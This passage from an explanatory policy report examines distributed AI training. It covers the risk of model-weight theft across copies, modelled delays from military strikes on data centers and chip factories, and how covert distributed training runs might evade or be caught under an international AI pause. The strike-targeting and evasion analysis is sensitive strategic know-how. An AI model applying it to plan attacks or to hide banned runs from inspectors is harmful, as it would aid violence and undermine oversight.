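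Some training has the same advantage. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the scores guide changes to the model's weights. Making the attempts only requires running the model, and the sites that do this can use weights a few updates old. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models over the internet, trained one of its models this way in 2025. In that run, the chips making attempts did four times as much computing as the chips adjusting the weights.

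#### Copies and theft

Extra copies of the weights protect against destruction but increase the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one. The table below shows both effects if an attack has a 50 percent chance of destroying each copy and spies have a 3 percent chance of stealing each one. Both numbers are invented, and the table treats every copy as independent.

| Copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance that at least one is stolen |
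|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 9% |
| 5 | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 26% |

The first few copies provide most of the protection against total loss. Going from five copies to ten makes total loss only 3 percentage points less likely but theft 12 points more likely. In practice the risks to different copies are linked, because one software flaw or disloyal engineer may give access to all of them.

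An owner can lower the risk of theft by encrypting a backup of the model and keeping the key somewhere else. That does not work for a site that is using the model, because its chips need the weights in readable form. A DiLoCo site normally holds a complete working copy, so spreading a run over 20 sites gives a thief 20 places to steal the model from.

The owner could instead split the weights so that each site holds only some of the model's layers, as several groups have done when training models over the internet. A thief at one site would get only part of the model. But each site would handle one stage of the computation, so losing a site would stop the run unless another site held the same layers.

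Whether theft or destruction of a model is worse for its owner depends on the rival. If an attack destroys every copy, the owner can train the model again as long as it still has the chips. After a theft, the owner still has its model, but the rival can use it too, and nobody can take the stolen copy back.

### A model of strikes on AI computing

A model published in July 2026 estimates how much strikes on computing would delay superintelligence in the United States or China. It treats progress as the result of more chips and better algorithms. Its forecast of algorithmic progress comes from the AI Futures Project, and it uses Epoch AI's data to divide the world's computing among sites. China's share of that computing falls from about 14 percent at first to 9 percent by the time of the strike, because the model assumes that the United States will have cut off some of China's supply.

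Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's computing in one attack causes only a small delay, because new chips add more computing each year than they did the year before.

The longest delay from attacking chip factories is nearly ten times the longest delay from attacking data centers. Ten or fewer plants make the most advanced chips or package them with their memory, and losing these plants would probably prevent more than 90 percent of new computing for years.

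Chip plants are hard to duplicate because they cost billions of dollars and depend on specialized machines and experienced staff. They carry out a stage of production for the whole world's AI industry, and most of the leading ones are in Taiwan. China would also hurt itself by destroying them, since it relies on imported and smuggled chips made by TSMC.

An attack on the factories works best early, before a country has the chips it needs, but governments are unlikely to risk one before they have seen very powerful AI. By then, the chips already in data centers act as a stockpile. Bombing both the data centers and the factories keeps the attack effective for longer but adds little to the longest delay. Returning every month to destroy 90 percent of the new computing capacity delays a country much more. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three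 years.

A three-year delay does little to stop a rival permanently, but it is very long in a close race. At the recent pace, an undamaged country's leading clusters would become 16 times as powerful in that time.

#### If computing grows more slowly

The small effect of a single attack depends on fast growth. Suppose a country's computing grows by a factor of g each year, an attack destroys a fraction f of it, and new chips still arrive on schedule. After t years the country has gᵗ − f times what it had before the attack. It is back where it started when gᵗ = 1 + f, so

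t = ln(1 + f) / ln(g)

| Yearly growth | Recovery after losing 50% | Recovery after losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 4 months | 7 months |
| Doubles | 7 months | 11 months |
| Rises by 20% | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |

A country that lost 90 percent of its chips but kept adding new ones as planned would be only 10 percent below its original plan after two years if it had planned to triple its computing each year. If it had planned to grow by 20 percent a year, it would still be more than 60 percent below.

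An attack could also slow the growth by discouraging investment. Private investors pay for most AI data centers, and many would hesitate to build another after an attack destroyed one. The July 2026 model assumes that the government would cover any shortfall and keep building at the original pace. A government might do that if it thought superintelligence was close and its rival was hostile. But it might instead negotiate, or voters might not want to pay for data centers that could also be attacked. In either case, the attack would achieve more than the model predicts.

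How long the loss of chips would set a country back also depends on how algorithms improve. If AI systems soon do most AI research, the country can make up for lost chips with better algorithms, but if progress depends more on large experiments, the loss would set it back for longer.

#### Pooling what survives

A government under attack could take over the surviving chips and give most of them to its leading project. In the model, the project receives 90 percent of what is left and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined strike on data centers and factories. After a strike on the factories alone, the leading project can have more computing than it would have had without an attack.

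A separate estimate gives this some support. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that pooling American computing would give the largest project four to five times as much as it had. At 4.5 times, an attack would have to destroy about 78 percent of the country's computing to leave that project with less than it had before pooling.

The surviving chips would be at many sites and of different types, so their usefulness for a large training run would depend on methods like DiLoCo. Taking the chips would also shut down services that businesses rely on. If the government had already pooled its computing before the attack, which is likely in a serious race, it would have no reserve left.

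#### Dozens of targets

A strike would have to hit several dozen data centers and factories to cause a delay of several years, and many of these sites have more than one building. Every earlier strike on a nuclear program involved far fewer main targets. Such a strike would be harder for China than for the United States, because the United States has more computing and China's forces are less able to attack across an ocean.

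An attack that destroyed only some of a project's sites might not be worth the risk. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. If one such site survived, its owner would fall behind the leaders but could still train capable models.

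### The exposure that dispersal adds

The sites in a distributed training run share a network and usually an owner, which makes it more likely that discovering one site will expose the others. This may be the main danger for a secret project, though it matters little to a company that publishes its sites' addresses.

Researchers have studied dispersed AI computing most closely for hidden projects that would break an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on large training runs. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

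Rahman, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that low-communication training leaves a gap in this plan. A well-funded developer could in principle spread a banned training run over many sites, each too small to require registration. Rahman proposes a stricter threshold that also counts the chips' memory, so that owners would have to register some clusters that fall below the limit on computing power.

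MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says that this change would nearly double the cost of a hidden run and require five times as many sites. Rahman's full paper, published a month later, also gives a fivefold increase in sites but puts the extra cost at roughly 50 percent for a run about half the size of GPT-4's. The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost, because a government could afford either cost estimate.

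Using five times as many sites could require five times as many people. Under Grimes's model, if a two-year project grew from 1,000 people to 5,000 and all of them knew its purpose, the chance of an inside leak would rise from 0.8 to 4 percent at the lowest leak rate and from 35 to 76 percent at the highest.

All of this depends on a simulation that goes far beyond what anyone has tried. Rahman based its main assumptions on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extended them to up to 250 times as many. Hidden runs could be easier or harder than the simulation suggests.

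#### Finding a distributed run

Small sites do not stand out in satellite images, so investigators would need other clues. Rahman recommends tracking chips, paying whistleblowers, tracing payments and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice. Spreading out a run makes some of these methods more effective, because the developer has to buy more chips and employ more people than it would for a single cluster. Inspecting one site might also reveal evidence that leads to the others.

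Rahman expects little from watching internet traffic. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists it as a possible response but warns that a competent developer might get around it. The paper also lists the option of lowering the size at which clusters need monitoring, which would bring inspectors into many more ordinary businesses.

MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret. Rahman is less sure that a government would fail. Unlike a company, which has to buy its chips on the open market and cannot stop its staff from talking to the police, a government can hide purchases in its own budget and punish informants. A foreign reward program may also never reach its workers. Rahman concludes that no single detection method would be enough against a determined state, though several together might expose it.
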